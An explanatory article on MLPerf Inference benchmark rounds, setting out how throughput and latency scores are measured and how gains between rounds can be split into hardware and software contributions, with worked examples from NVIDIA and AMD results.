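# Round-over-round throughput gains in MLPerf Inference results

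## What an MLPerf Inference score measures

MLPerf Inference is a set of standard tests that measure how fast computer systems run trained AI models. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, maintains the tests and publishes the results in dated releases called rounds. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies enter their own systems. Most large entries are servers built around accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic.

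Scores tend to rise from one round to the next, and vendors and news outlets cite the increases as evidence of how fast AI hardware is improving. When the latest round came out in September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported a gain of up to 1.6 times from NVIDIA's software since the previous round. It also reported that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chip led the older GB300 by 95%. These figures measure different things, and readers need to know what the tests hold constant to interpret either one.

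### The rounds

Work on the MLPerf tests began in 2018. According to Intel's *What is MLPerf?*, the MLCommons consortium formed in late 2020 to expand the effort. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design of the inference tests, drawing on more than 200 engineers and practitioners from over 30 organizations. In October 2019, 14 organizations submitted more than 600 results for version 0.5, and 595 passed the audit.

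MLCommons now aims to publish results about every six months.

| Year | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | v0.5 |
| 2020 | | v0.7 |
| 2021 | v1.0 | v1.1 |
| 2022 | v2.0 | v2.1 (8 September) |
| 2023 | v3.0 (5 April) | v3.1 |
| 2024 | v4.0 | v4.1 (28 August) |
| 2025 | v5.0 (2 April) | v5.1 (9 September) |
| 2026 | v6.0 (1 April) | v6.1 (16 September) |

A score is a few weeks old when it is published, because submissions first go through a period of review and objections. For v2.1, MLCommons scheduled submission for 5 August 2022 and publication for 31 August, but the results came out on 8 September. Vendors keep improving their software in the meantime, and those improvements can't be reflected in scores until the next round.

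### How a test runs

Each test specifies a trained model, a dataset, an accuracy target and a scenario, which is the pattern in which requests arrive. The main image test of the first round used ResNet-50, a model that labels photographs. The 32-bit reference version labels 76.46% of the test images correctly, and Reddi and colleagues required every entrant to reach 99% of that figure, or 75.70%. Without such a target, an entrant could increase speed by sacrificing accuracy.

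Language models now follow the same scheme. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, joined the suite in v5.1. MLCommons built the test from public collections of mathematics, science and coding problems, with responses that average 3,880 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Throughput counts every token the model generates, including its intermediate reasoning, while the accuracy check covers only the final answer. Entrants must reach 99% of the reference model's accuracy, which MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives as 81.9%. Some language tests also check answer length, because a model that cuts its answers short finishes sooner. On Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, the average answer must be more than 90% as long as the reference answer.

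Every entrant must use a program called the load generator to time its system. The system under test first loads its data and warms up, which is not timed. The load generator then sends requests in the pattern of the scenario, records when each answer comes back, computes the score and checks whether the run was valid. In a separate accuracy run, it sends the whole dataset, and a script checks the answers against the accuracy target.

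Speed and accuracy runs normally use the same dataset, but the v6.0 test based on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, uses different ones. MLCommons (2026) measures the model's speed on summaries of medical articles and its accuracy on much harder problems in mathematics, science and programming. Two extra checks link the speed and accuracy runs. One tests accuracy in the same mode that produces the speed score, and the other requires the average answer length to stay within 10% of the reference.

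The scenarios differ in how requests arrive and in what counts as the score:

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | All at once | Total throughput |
| Server | At random times | Highest throughput that meets the response-time limits |
| Interactive | At random times | The same, under much tighter limits |
| Single-stream | Each one after the previous answer | Response time that 90% of requests stay within |
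| Multistream (since v2.0) | Eight inputs together, after the previous eight | Response time that 99% of requests stay within |

### Latency as a score and latency as a limit

The score in the Single-stream scenario is latency, the delay between a request and its answer, so lower is better. NVIDIA reported 21 seconds in v6.0 for Wan 2.2, a model that generates video from text. Latency does not count in the Offline scenario. In the Server scenario, a system must answer within a time limit, and answering faster improves its score only if it uses the spare time to handle more requests.

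The load generator imitates traffic on a public website by spacing Server requests according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model of independent arrivals. The average rate is constant, but requests bunch together and thin out by chance. Write λ for the average number of requests per second, T for the response time and L for the limit. The score in a typical first-round vision test is then

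score = the largest λ for which P(T ≤ L) ≥ 0.99.

An early draft of the rules (MLPerf, 2019) describes how the load generator searches for this number. It tries a rate, raises it if the run passes or lowers it if the run fails, and narrows the range until it has a candidate. It then repeats the run five times to see whether the rate holds.

As λ rises, requests begin to queue, and the slowest 1% exceed the limit even though the chip may still have unused capacity. A chip works most efficiently when it processes inputs in large batches, but in the Server scenario it has to wait for those inputs to arrive, and the wait counts toward the response time. NVIDIA said that good Server performance on ResNet-50 depends largely on collecting as many images as possible within the 15-millisecond limit.

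The latency limit reduces throughput much more for some models than for others. On one of NVIDIA's 70-watt chips, ResNet-50 processed 5,193 images per second in the Server scenario and 5,622 in Offline, a drop of 8%. On the same chip, throughput for a translation model called GNMT dropped 44%, from 354 sentences per second in Offline to 198 in Server, even though its limit was much looser, at 250 milliseconds.

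To establish that 99% of requests really meet the limit, Reddi and colleagues borrowed the arithmetic of opinion polls. For a target share p, they set the margin of error at (1 − p)/20 and required

N = z² × p(1 − p) / margin²

requests, where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. With p = 0.99 this gives 262,742 requests, which they rounded up to 270,336. Runs are shorter now: under MLCommons' later *Submission Guidelines*, Server runs can stop early and finish in around ten minutes.

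A chatbot's answer arrives piece by piece, so most large language model tests have two latency limits. One limits the time to first token, which is the delay before any text appears. The other limits the time per output token, which is the average gap between tokens after that. In the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS tests, both limits apply at the 99th percentile.

| Test | Server: first token, later tokens | Interactive: first token, later tokens |
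|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 s, 80 ms | 1.5 s, 15 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3 s, 80 ms | 2 s, 15 ms |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 s, 200 ms | 0.45 s, 40 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 s, 100 ms | 0.5 s, 30 ms |

For DeepSeek-R1, the Server scenario's limit of 80 milliseconds per token means at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user, and the Interactive scenario's limit of 15 milliseconds means about 67. The Interactive scenario thus requires a token rate roughly five times as high, and it also cuts the time allowed to first token by a factor of 1.3. At the slowest permitted pace, an answer of average length takes a little over five minutes in the Server scenario and just under one minute in the Interactive scenario.

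Tighter response-time limits usually mean smaller batches, which produce fewer tokens per second on the same hardware. NVIDIA's best v6.0 figures for DeepSeek-R1 were about 2.49 million tokens per second in the Offline scenario, 1.56 million in Server and 0.25 million in Interactive. The drop may not reflect the limits alone, because NVIDIA drew its table of results from seven separate entries and neighboring figures may come from different machines. In the same table, GPT-OSS 120B is faster in Server than in Offline. A response-time limit cannot cause that by itself, so the systems or the runs must have differed in some other way.

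### What entrants may change

MLCommons sorts results into two divisions, Closed and Open. In the Closed division, submitters must run a model equivalent to the reference and meet its accuracy target. The Open division allows a different model or retraining and has no accuracy threshold. Reddi and colleagues warned that Open results are generally not comparable even with one another, so a sensible calculation of progress between rounds starts with Closed results.

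A separate label gives the system's availability. MLCommons says on its results page that Available systems contain only parts that customers can buy or rent in the cloud. Preview systems must qualify as Available by the next round. RDI (Research, Development, or Internal) systems are experimental or in-house machines. The label describes the system at the time of submission. NVIDIA's H200 entered v4.0 as Preview because customers could not yet get it, but AIwire (2024) reported that it was on the market by the time the results came out.

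Inside the Closed division, entrants still have a great deal of freedom. The 2019 rules list what they may do, and most of it concerns the serving stack, the software between the model and the chip:

- Store and compute the model's weights in smaller number formats. The first round's list ran from 32-bit floating point down to 4-bit integers. Smaller numbers take less memory and less time to move, and the accuracy target limits how far an entrant can go.
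- Rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip, or fuse several operations into one.
- Change the batch size from moment to moment.
- Process requests out of order, as long as the response times hold.

Entrants may not retrain the model, replace its weights or prune it (remove unneeded weights). The rules also forbid storing answers for reuse, merging identical requests, and using knowledge of the load generator to predict lulls and spikes in traffic. Some of these bans are unrealistic, as Reddi and colleagues conceded. A real translation service can reuse its translation of a common phrase such as "I love you". But the test datasets are small enough for a large system to store whole, and its score would then measure how quickly it looks up stored answers. The list of permitted techniques has grown since 2019, most notably with speculative decoding,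 which predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass of the model.

Because submitters have this much room for tuning, a score measures the whole system, including its software. The software company Red Hat used NVIDIA's B200 for its v6.0 entry on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text. Red Hat says this entry beat the best one on the B300, the B200's successor, by 50% in the Server scenario.

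### From two scores to a gain

The gain between two rounds is a ratio, taken on one test in one scenario:

gain = score in the later round / score in the earlier round

A gain of 1.5 means 50% more throughput. When the score is a latency, the gain is the old score divided by the new one, so a drop from 20 seconds to 10 is a gain of 2.

The division is easy. Whether the answer means anything depends on what else changed between the two rounds:

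- The chip. With the same chip model in both rounds the ratio is a same-chip gain, and most of it usually comes from software. With a new chip against its predecessor it is a generational gain, which mixes hardware and software.
- The number of chips. Scores are for whole systems, so a larger machine scores higher with no improvement in anything.
- The accuracy target. Several tests come in two versions, at 99% and 99.9% of the reference accuracy, and the stricter one can rule out the fastest number formats.
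- The latency limits. A DeepSeek-R1 Server score and an Interactive score do not form a gain, though both are in tokens per second.
- The rules. Up to v1.1 the Multistream score was the number of inputs a system could handle per request; from v2.0 it was a response time. A ratio across that break has no meaning at all.

MLCommons makes part of this list binding on anyone who quotes results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require comparisons to use the same test and scenario, from versions that MLCommons has declared compatible. Comparisons must also state any difference in version, division, availability category or chip count. Quoted results need a retrieval date, which is sensible, since MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates scores after publication.

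To get around differences in system size, readers and vendors often divide a system's throughput by its number of accelerators. The published results list the accelerator count, so anyone can do this, but the quotient is a derived figure and MLCommons does not allow anyone to present it as an official MLPerf metric. If n is the number of chips and s the throughput per chip, a system's score is n × s, and the gain splits into two factors:

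gain = (n later / n earlier) × (s later / s earlier)

A company that entered 72 chips in one round and 288 in the next could report a fourfold gain with no change in throughput per chip. Chip count also affects rankings within a round. HardverFokusz.hu reported that in v6.1 a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in both the Offline and Server scenarios, while NVIDIA's large entries used 288 chips. That ranking does not establish that the AMD chip is faster than NVIDIA's.

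Per-chip throughput can mislead because the chips in a large system don't work independently. They spend part of their time exchanging data, and the result also depends on the network and the scheduler. A per-chip gain is most reliable when both systems have the same number of chips, in which case total throughput shows the same relative gain.

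## Gains on the same chip from software

The best-documented same-chip gain belongs to NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack in which fast links connect 72 GPUs of the Blackwell Ultra generation. The rack made its debut in v5.1 and returned six months later in v6.0. NVIDIA published per-chip throughput from both rounds for DeepSeek-R1 and for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The figures are in tokens per second per GPU:

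| Test | Scenario | v5.1 | v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

NVIDIA's headline figure, a gain of up to 2.7 times, applies only to the first row. The geometric mean of the four gains, the usual average for ratios, is about 1.7 times.

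NVIDIA also said that the cost of producing a token had fallen by more than 60%. If hardware and power costs stay the same, the saving per token is 1 − 1/gain, or 63% for a throughput gain of 2.7. It is only 17% for Llama 3.1 405B in the Offline scenario, so the saving depends heavily on the model and the kind of traffic.

### Splitting the Server gain

On both models, the Server gain is larger than the Offline gain. Server throughput can rise because the system does more work per second overall, or because it loses less of its capacity to the response-time limits. Write r for Server throughput divided by Offline throughput. Then

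Server gain = Offline gain × (r later / r earlier)

For DeepSeek-R1, r rose from 0.50 to 0.82, a factor of 1.65, and 1.68 × 1.65 gives the 2.77 in the table. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. By that measure, losing less throughput to the limits accounts for 49% of the Server gain. For Llama 3.1 405B, r rose from 0.76 to 0.96, a factor of 1.26, which accounts for 55% of the gain.

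This source of improvement runs out as r, the ratio of Server to Offline throughput, approaches 1, because Server throughput rarely exceeds Offline throughput by much. Llama 3.1 405B is already close to that limit. In v6.0, NVIDIA recorded 19,512 tokens per second for the whole rack in Offline, 18,628 in Server and 18,365 in Interactive. Throughput under the tightest latency limits, those of Interactive, was only 6% lower than in Offline, so later Server gains on that model will have to come almost entirely from higher throughput overall.

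### Different companies and system sizes

In both Llama 3.1 405B rows, the figures for both rounds come from NVIDIA's own 72-GPU rack. The DeepSeek-R1 rows are a less direct comparison because their v5.1 figures come from NVIDIA's full rack, while cloud companies produced the v6.0 figures on parts of a rack. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* lists 64,510 tokens per second in the Server scenario on eight GPUs, which gives the table's 8,064 per GPU. The Offline figure of 9,821 matches the result CoreWeave reports, also on eight GPUs.

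Other pairs of entries show how much these differences matter. The gains below are for DeepSeek-R1 from v5.1 to v6.0. CoreWeave published its gains as rounded ratios, and the rest are calculated from the reported throughput.

| Chip | Submitter, v5.1 then v6.0 | GPUs | Server gain | Offline gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | NVIDIA, then Nebius (Server) and CoreWeave (Offline) | 72, then 8 | 2.77 | 1.68 |
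| GB300 | NVIDIA, then Nebius | 72, then 72 | 2.75 | 1.60 |
| GB300 | NVIDIA both times | 72, then 288 | 1.86 | 1.48 |
| GB300 | CoreWeave both times | 8, then 8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| GB200 | NVIDIA both times | 72, then 72 | 2.01 | 1.68 |

Correcting for system size barely changes the 2.7x figure, since Nebius reached 2.75x with a full rack. The change of company affects it more. Where one company submitted both results, the Server gain was about 2x, and smaller losses to the response-time limits account for between a quarter and a little over a third of that gain, rather than half. A good part of the 2.7x figure therefore reflects how well Nebius tuned its system for Server traffic. In v6.0, Nebius got 45% more Server throughput than CoreWeave from the same number of the same GPUs, while its Offline throughput was 3% lower.

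After v6.0, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page attributed the 2.7x gain to "software optimizations alone". That is fair if software includes each operator's configuration, but it does not mean that anyone who owned a GB300 rack in September 2025 could get 2.7 times the throughput by installing an update. CoreWeave's doubling is a better guide to what an existing operator gained.

Within a rack, the number of GPUs had little effect on throughput per GPU. When Nebius went from eight GPUs to 72, throughput per GPU fell by about 1% in Server and 2% in Offline. NVIDIA's entry joined four racks over a network, for a total of 288 GPUs. Its throughput works out to about 8,660 tokens per second per GPU in Offline and 5,400 in Server, which is 7% and 32% below Nebius's single rack. Since the two companies tuned their systems separately, size may not explain the whole difference.

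It doesn't seem to be a fixed effect of size either. For v6.1, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page gives a scaling efficiency of 99% for four GB300 racks, so each GPU delivered almost as much throughput as in a single rack. NVIDIA doesn't name the test behind that figure, so it may not be DeepSeek-R1.

### What NVIDIA changed for the returning scenarios

Smaller number formats, a common source of gains, explain little here because NVIDIA already stored most of DeepSeek-R1's weights in a 4-bit format at the GB300's debut. It also stored the key-value cache, which holds the model's working data about earlier tokens, in 8 bits. CoreWeave lists the same 4-bit format for its v6.0 entry.

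NVIDIA credits changes in how the GPUs share the work. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each of its expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Even at 4 bits per weight, its 671 billion parameters would take about 336 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes of memory on one GB300 GPU, so NVIDIA splits the model across GPUs. For attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the text before it, each GPU handles its own set of requests. For the expert layers, each GPU holds some of the experts, and each token is sent to the GPUs holding the experts that will process it.

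The first change credited with raising throughput was the use of faster and fewer kernels. A kernel normally reads its input from memory, does its calculation and writes the result back. If the next kernel needs that result, it has to read it from memory. Fusing the two kernels keeps the intermediate result on the chip, which saves a write, a read and the time to launch a second kernel. These savings recur in every layer and for every token, so they raise throughput in both the Offline and Server scenarios.

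The second change balanced attention work better across GPUs. New prompts differ in length, and processing a long one takes much more computation than adding one token to an answer already under way. If one GPU receives several long prompts at once, the others finish their attention work early and must wait for its tokens before they can complete the expert layers. NVIDIA's scheduler distributes the prompts so that the GPUs finish at about the same time. NVIDIA used an earlier version of this technique in its v5.1 entry and improved it for v6.0.

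Balancing probably helps Server more than Offline. In Offline, the scheduler has every request from the start and can arrange them freely. Server requests arrive at random, and one overloaded GPU can push enough answers past the latency limits to force a lower request rate for the whole system. This would fit the large rise in r, though NVIDIA doesn't say how much each change contributed.

Red Hat published a breakdown of its software gains for the speech recognition model Whisper on H200 GPUs. Tuning the batch size raised throughput by 40%. Letting the CPU schedule new work without stopping the GPU added 12.8%, and recording sequences of GPU operations and replaying them together added 6%. If these gains multiply, throughput rose by a factor of about 1.67, as large as the GB300's Offline gain on DeepSeek-R1. Red Hat made these gains while tuning for a single round, so they don't measure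 improvement between rounds, but they show how much throughput an entrant can lose through ordinary configuration choices.

### What NVIDIA added for the Interactive test

NVIDIA used different techniques for DeepSeek-R1's Interactive scenario, which joined the suite in v6.0 and so has no earlier score to measure a gain against. NVIDIA doesn't credit these techniques for the 2.77x gain. They address the inefficiency of the small batches that tight response-time limits require. With small batches, a GPU spends most of its time loading weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit partly idle.

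- **Separating prompt processing from text generation.** A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of computation. It generates its answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. If both happen on the same GPU, a long prompt can hold up the answers of other users. NVIDIA gives the two jobs to separate groups of GPUs and tunes each group for its own job.
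- **Spreading the experts over more GPUs.** Each GPU then holds fewer experts and has fewer weights to load at every step. The price is more traffic between GPUs, which the fast links inside the rack make affordable.
- **Multi-token prediction.** NVIDIA's form of speculative decoding predicts up to three additional tokens at a time. Checking them uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go to waste.
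- **Routing by cost.** The software that distributes requests estimates how much computation each one would need on different groups of GPUs, and uses the estimates to decide where to send it.

Under limits this tight, the size of the linked system has a large effect on the score per chip. NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack produced 250,634 tokens per second in Interactive, or about 3,480 per GPU. The best server with eight B300s, which are also Blackwell Ultra GPUs, produced 4,935 tokens per second, or about 620 per GPU. In the Server scenario, Nebius's rack scored only 6% higher per chip than its own eight-GPU B300 server. Different companies made the two Interactive entries, so tuning may explain part of the gap. But an eight-GPU server also has far fewer GPUs over which to spread the experts. A comparison of Interactive scores between rounds would therefore need to use systems of the same size.

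### Other chips and other rounds

The GB200, the GB300's predecessor, gained as much from software in the Offline scenario. NVIDIA ran it in 72-GPU racks in both rounds, and its throughput per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 4,024 to 6,752 tokens per second in Offline and from 2,327 to 4,668 in Server. This is probably the cleanest DeepSeek-R1 comparison, since the submitter, chip and number of chips stayed the same.

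Gains were much smaller on a small model. Lambda, another cloud company, reported gains of up to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B with eight B200 GPUs, with the highest gain in the Offline scenario. The v5.1 baseline came from the server maker Lenovo, so this comparison is also between different companies' entries. Lambda attributes the whole difference to newer versions of NVIDIA's inference and GPU programming software. The model fits easily on one GPU and Lambda did not split it across chips, so there was no communication between GPUs to speed up and there were no shared expert layers to balance.

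As a rough estimate, AMD's MI355X gained about 15% on Llama 2 70B in the Server scenario between v5.1 and v6.0. In v5.1, AMD measured its throughput at 2.7 times that of the older MI325X. For v6.0, StorageReview reported 3.1 times, at 100,282 tokens per second. The estimate assumes that both ratios use the same MI325X score. The v5.1 result was in the Open division, although AMD says it met all the Closed rules. That result already used a 4-bit format, so the estimated gain doesn't include any speedup from switching to 4-bit.

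NVIDIA reports a software gain of up to 1.6 times from v6.0 to v6.1 but doesn't name the test or scenario. Readers therefore can't compare the figure with a particular row of the GB300 table or multiply it by the 2.77 to get a full-year gain.

*NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (Daws, 2026) reported that NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots and other devices, cut its running time on a multi-step agent test by a factor of 6.4. This figure does not measure a gain since v6.0, because the edge agent test was new in v6.1, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). No earlier official score exists, so the 6.4 must rest on some other baseline.

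*MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that the best Llama 2 70B systems performed up to 50% better than the best in v5.0. This figure compares the leading system in each round, regardless of which chip it used.

### Whether gains shrink as a chip ages

The v6.0 results only partly support the idea that software gains are largest just after a chip's launch, when engineers have had little time to learn how to use it. The GB200 had entered MLPerf one round before the GB300, but its Offline gain on DeepSeek-R1 was no smaller.

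Gains may depend more on the age of the test than on the age of the chip. DeepSeek-R1 was new in v5.1, so every chip's first score on it was an early attempt. Llama 3.1 405B had been in the suite longer, and the GB300 gained less on it in both scenarios. But Llama 3.1 8B was also new in v5.1 and improved by only 9%, so a new test doesn't guarantee a large gain. The biggest gains came where the test was new and the model was hard to spread over many GPUs. These comparisons cover one six-month interval and mostly one company's chips, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

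First scores are low partly because entrants run out of time. Red Hat improved its GPT-OSS 120B results on AMD's MI350X by 20% in Offline and 24% in Server after the v6.0 submission date. If an entrant submits such improvements in the next round, they will count as six months of progress even if the work took a few weeks.

For these reasons, the GB300's best result is a poor basis for an annual rate. A gain of 2.77 times every six months would compound to 7.7 times in a year. To repeat that gain on DeepSeek-R1, an entrant could get a factor of at most about 1.22 by raising Server throughput to the Offline level. Offline throughput would then have to grow 2.27 times on the same chip, compared with 1.68 times in the first six months, when the easiest improvements were still available. The switch from NVIDIA's debut entry to Nebius's better-tuned one also raised the ratio, and another six months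 of software work would not automatically repeat that increase.

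## Gains from new chips, and how far they can be separated from software

New chips also raise scores. The simplest way to measure the gain is to compare a new chip with its predecessor in the same round, since engineers had until the same date to tune both. The table gives these ratios per chip. The v6.1 ratios use scores from NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, divided by the number of chips.

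| New chip over old | Test | Round | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 over H200 (unverified) | DeepSeek-R1 | v5.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | |
| GB300 over GB200 | DeepSeek-R1 | v5.1 | 1.45 | 1.25 | |
| GB300 over GB200 | DeepSeek-R1 | v6.1 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| GB300 over GB200 | GPT-OSS 120B | v6.1 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| GB300 over GB200 | Llama 2 70B | v6.1 | 1.27 | 1.04 | |
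| Vera Rubin over GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 | v6.1 | 1.75 | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | Qwen3-VL | v6.1 | 1.83 | 1.92 | 3.74 |
| AMD MI355X over MI325X | Llama 2 70B | v5.1 | | 2.7 | |
| AMD MI355X over MI325X | Llama 2 70B | v6.0 | | 3.1 | |

A table that included chips from 2019 would have to switch tests partway, because none of the tests in NVIDIA's v6.1 results existed then. ResNet-50 scores are in images per second, so they can't be compared directly with Vera Rubin's 1.18 million tokens per second. Linking them would require chips that ran both an old test and a newer one, so that the speedups on each test could be multiplied together. The result would combine gains in image labeling and text generation, so it would not be the gain on any real workload.

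Even among recent chips, some comparisons rely on results that MLCommons had not verified. NVIDIA states that the GB300 delivers about five times Hopper's throughput on DeepSeek-R1, but this model joined the suite only in v5.1, after NVIDIA had moved on from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. NVIDIA therefore used its own unverified H200 runs as the baseline. They gave 1,253 tokens per second per GPU in Offline and 556 in Server, and the exact ratios are 4.7 in Offline and 5.2 in Server.

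AMD's ratio, which compares two chips, probably rose from 2.7 to 3.1 because of software gains on the MI355X. NVIDIA's 2.7x for the GB300, from the same round as AMD's 3.1, compares that chip's results at two dates. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called that round's results only partially comparable because the chipmakers used different models, scenarios and system configurations.

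### GB300 against GB200

The GB300 is a modest revision of the GB200. According to NVIDIA, its peak 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast, its attention-layer arithmetic is twice as fast, and its memory capacity is 1.5 times as large. In v5.1, NVIDIA ran both chips in 72-GPU racks. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* reported a 45% lead for the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1 in Offline, but the lead in Server was only 25%.

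A simple model helps to relate these gains to the 1.5x. Suppose the GB200 spends a fraction f of its running time on work that the GB300 does 1.5 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

gain = 1 / (1 − f + f/1.5)

A gain of 1.45 requires f to be about 0.93, and a gain of 1.25 requires 0.60. These fractions are rough because the model leaves out the faster attention layers. They are consistent with Offline runs keeping the arithmetic units busy almost all the time, and Server runs spending more time on work that faster arithmetic can't shorten.

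The v6.1 results allow a better-controlled check, because CoreWeave entered both chips in 72-GPU racks. The GB300 led by 31% in Offline and 29% in Server on GPT-OSS 120B. On Llama 2 70B, it led by 27% in Offline and 4% in Server.

When responses must be fast, the GB300's advantage over the GB200 nearly disappears. NVIDIA's own racks differed by only 7% on GPT-OSS 120B in the Interactive scenario. On Wan 2.2, the GB200 rack finished a single video in 5.73 seconds and the GB300 rack took 5.81. This may be because memory speed limits a GPU when batches are small, and NVIDIA's list of improvements includes more memory but not faster memory.

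The measured gain from a new chip can depend more on which entries are compared than on the chips themselves. In v6.0, NVIDIA's GB200 rack produced 4,668 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in the Server scenario. In the same round, test and scenario, NVIDIA's own 288-GPU GB300 entry achieved 1.16 times that throughput per GPU, and Nebius's best GB300 entry achieved 1.73 times.

### Vera Rubin's debut

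Vera Rubin entered v6.1 as a rack of 72 chips. NVIDIA marks the results as Preview, so the system did not yet have to be on sale. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as the GB300, so extra memory capacity can't explain the gain. According to NVIDIA (2026), the new chips use newer generations of memory (HBM4) and of the links between GPUs.

NVIDIA's claim that Vera Rubin delivers up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput matches one result, Qwen3-VL in the Interactive scenario. Vera Rubin handled 1,307 queries per second there, and a GB300 rack of the same size handled 349. The latency limit is 1.5 seconds in Interactive and 12 seconds in Server. Moving from Server to the tighter limit cut Vera Rubin's throughput by 44% and the GB300's by 71%.

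That result may overstate the new chip's advantage. Qwen3-VL had no Interactive scenario in v6.0, so the GB300's score was also a first attempt and probably left room for tuning. The geometric mean of the six ratios in the table is about 2.3.

The 95% reported in the press is harder to match to a specific result. HardverFokusz.hu gave it in a passage on DeepSeek-R1 without stating the scenario. NVIDIA's listed scores on that model give leads of 75% in Offline, 132% in Server and 151% in Interactive. The lead closest to 95% in the table is 92%, for Qwen3-VL in Server.

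One possible explanation is that the 95% figure compares single racks. NVIDIA's list compares Vera Rubin's 72 chips with 288 GB300s in four racks, and the larger system loses more throughput to the response-time limits. Vera Rubin would lead by exactly 95% in Server if a single GB300 rack reached about 8,375 tokens per second per GPU. That score is plausible, since Nebius reached about 8,000 with one rack in v6.0. Vera Rubin's Server throughput per GPU is about 2.0 times that older result, compared with 2.3 times the four-rack result, and 2.0 is probably the fairer number.

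### Splitting a gain between chip and software

Someone who compares this round's new chip with last round's old one gets a gain from both sources. A simple identity separates them:

total gain = (new chip / old chip, both in this round) × (old chip in this round / old chip in the last round)

The first factor is the generational gain and the second is the same-chip gain. The table splits the per-chip gain on DeepSeek-R1, from the GB300 in v6.0 to Vera Rubin in v6.1, into these two factors. The Offline and Server rows use NVIDIA's 288-GPU GB300 results in both rounds. The Interactive row uses single-rack results, from NVIDIA in v6.0 and from Microsoft's Azure in v6.1.

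| Scenario | Total gain | Vera Rubin / GB300 in v6.1 | GB300 in v6.1 / v6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1.90 | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| Server | 3.02 | 2.32 | 1.30 |
| Interactive | 2.60 | 2.51 | 1.04 |

On a log scale, the new chip accounts for 87% of the Offline gain, 76% of the Server gain and 96% of the Interactive gain. But the identity holds for any numbers, including badly chosen ones. If the v6.0 baseline in Server is Nebius's 8,064 tokens per second per GPU instead of NVIDIA's 5,400, the same-chip factor becomes 0.87. It falls below 1 because the baseline moved from Nebius's well-tuned system to a much larger one, not because six months of software work made the GB300 slower.

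The identity also hides a choice about which round supplies the generational gain. For the GB200 and GB300 a reader can test how much that matters, because both chips have DeepSeek-R1 scores in both v5.1 and v6.1. These are the Offline figures in tokens per second per GPU:

| Chip | v5.1 | v6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4,024 | 7,261 |
| GB300 | 5,842 | 9,393 |

Going from the GB200 in v5.1 to the GB300 in v6.1 is a gain of 2.33. Two routes lead there:

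- Improve the software on the GB200 and then change the chip: 1.80 × 1.29.
- Change the chip first and then improve the software on the GB300: 1.45 × 1.61.

Both routes are correct, but the chip accounts for 30% of the Offline gain by the first and 44% by the second. In Server, it accounts for about a fifth of a threefold gain by either route. Some of the Offline discrepancy may come from differences between the entries, since the v5.1 systems were single racks from NVIDIA and the v6.1 systems were 288-GPU systems from NVIDIA and Azure.

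Over that year, software and tuning raised throughput more than the move from GB200 to GB300 did, while most of the jump to Vera Rubin came with the new chip. This is roughly what one would expect, since GB300 is a revision of GB200 and Vera Rubin is a new generation.

### Why the split isn't clean

Only one route is available for Vera Rubin, because it has no v6.0 score and that round's software was not built for it. If the chip and the software make each other more effective, the identity has no separate term for the combined effect, which is counted in one factor or the other.

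Number formats are the clearest example of how chip and software gains mix. DeepSeek-R1's original weights use 8 bits each. NVIDIA converts most of them to NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, with a software recipe that keeps the answers accurate enough to pass the benchmark's accuracy test. Blackwell GPUs have circuits that calculate directly in NVFP4, and Hopper GPUs such as the H200 don't. The speedup requires both the recipe and the circuits, but all of it counts as a gain from the chip when Blackwell is compared with the H200 in the same round.

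Larger linked systems have a similar effect. In v5.1, NVIDIA compared three systems on Llama 3.1 405B in the Interactive scenario. A GB200 rack that used separate GPUs for prompts and for answers delivered nearly 1.5 times the throughput per GPU of an eight-GPU B200 server that handled both on the same GPUs, and more than five times that of an eight-GPU H200 server. The B200 server therefore delivered at least 3.3 times the throughput of the H200 server, which is closer to what the change of chip contributed. NVIDIA credits much of the remaining factor of 1.5 to the way the software divides the work, but that method depends on fast links among many GPUs. The fivefold figure also needs caution because an early version of NVIDIA's post described the Blackwell result as an Open division entry and the Hopper one as Closed.

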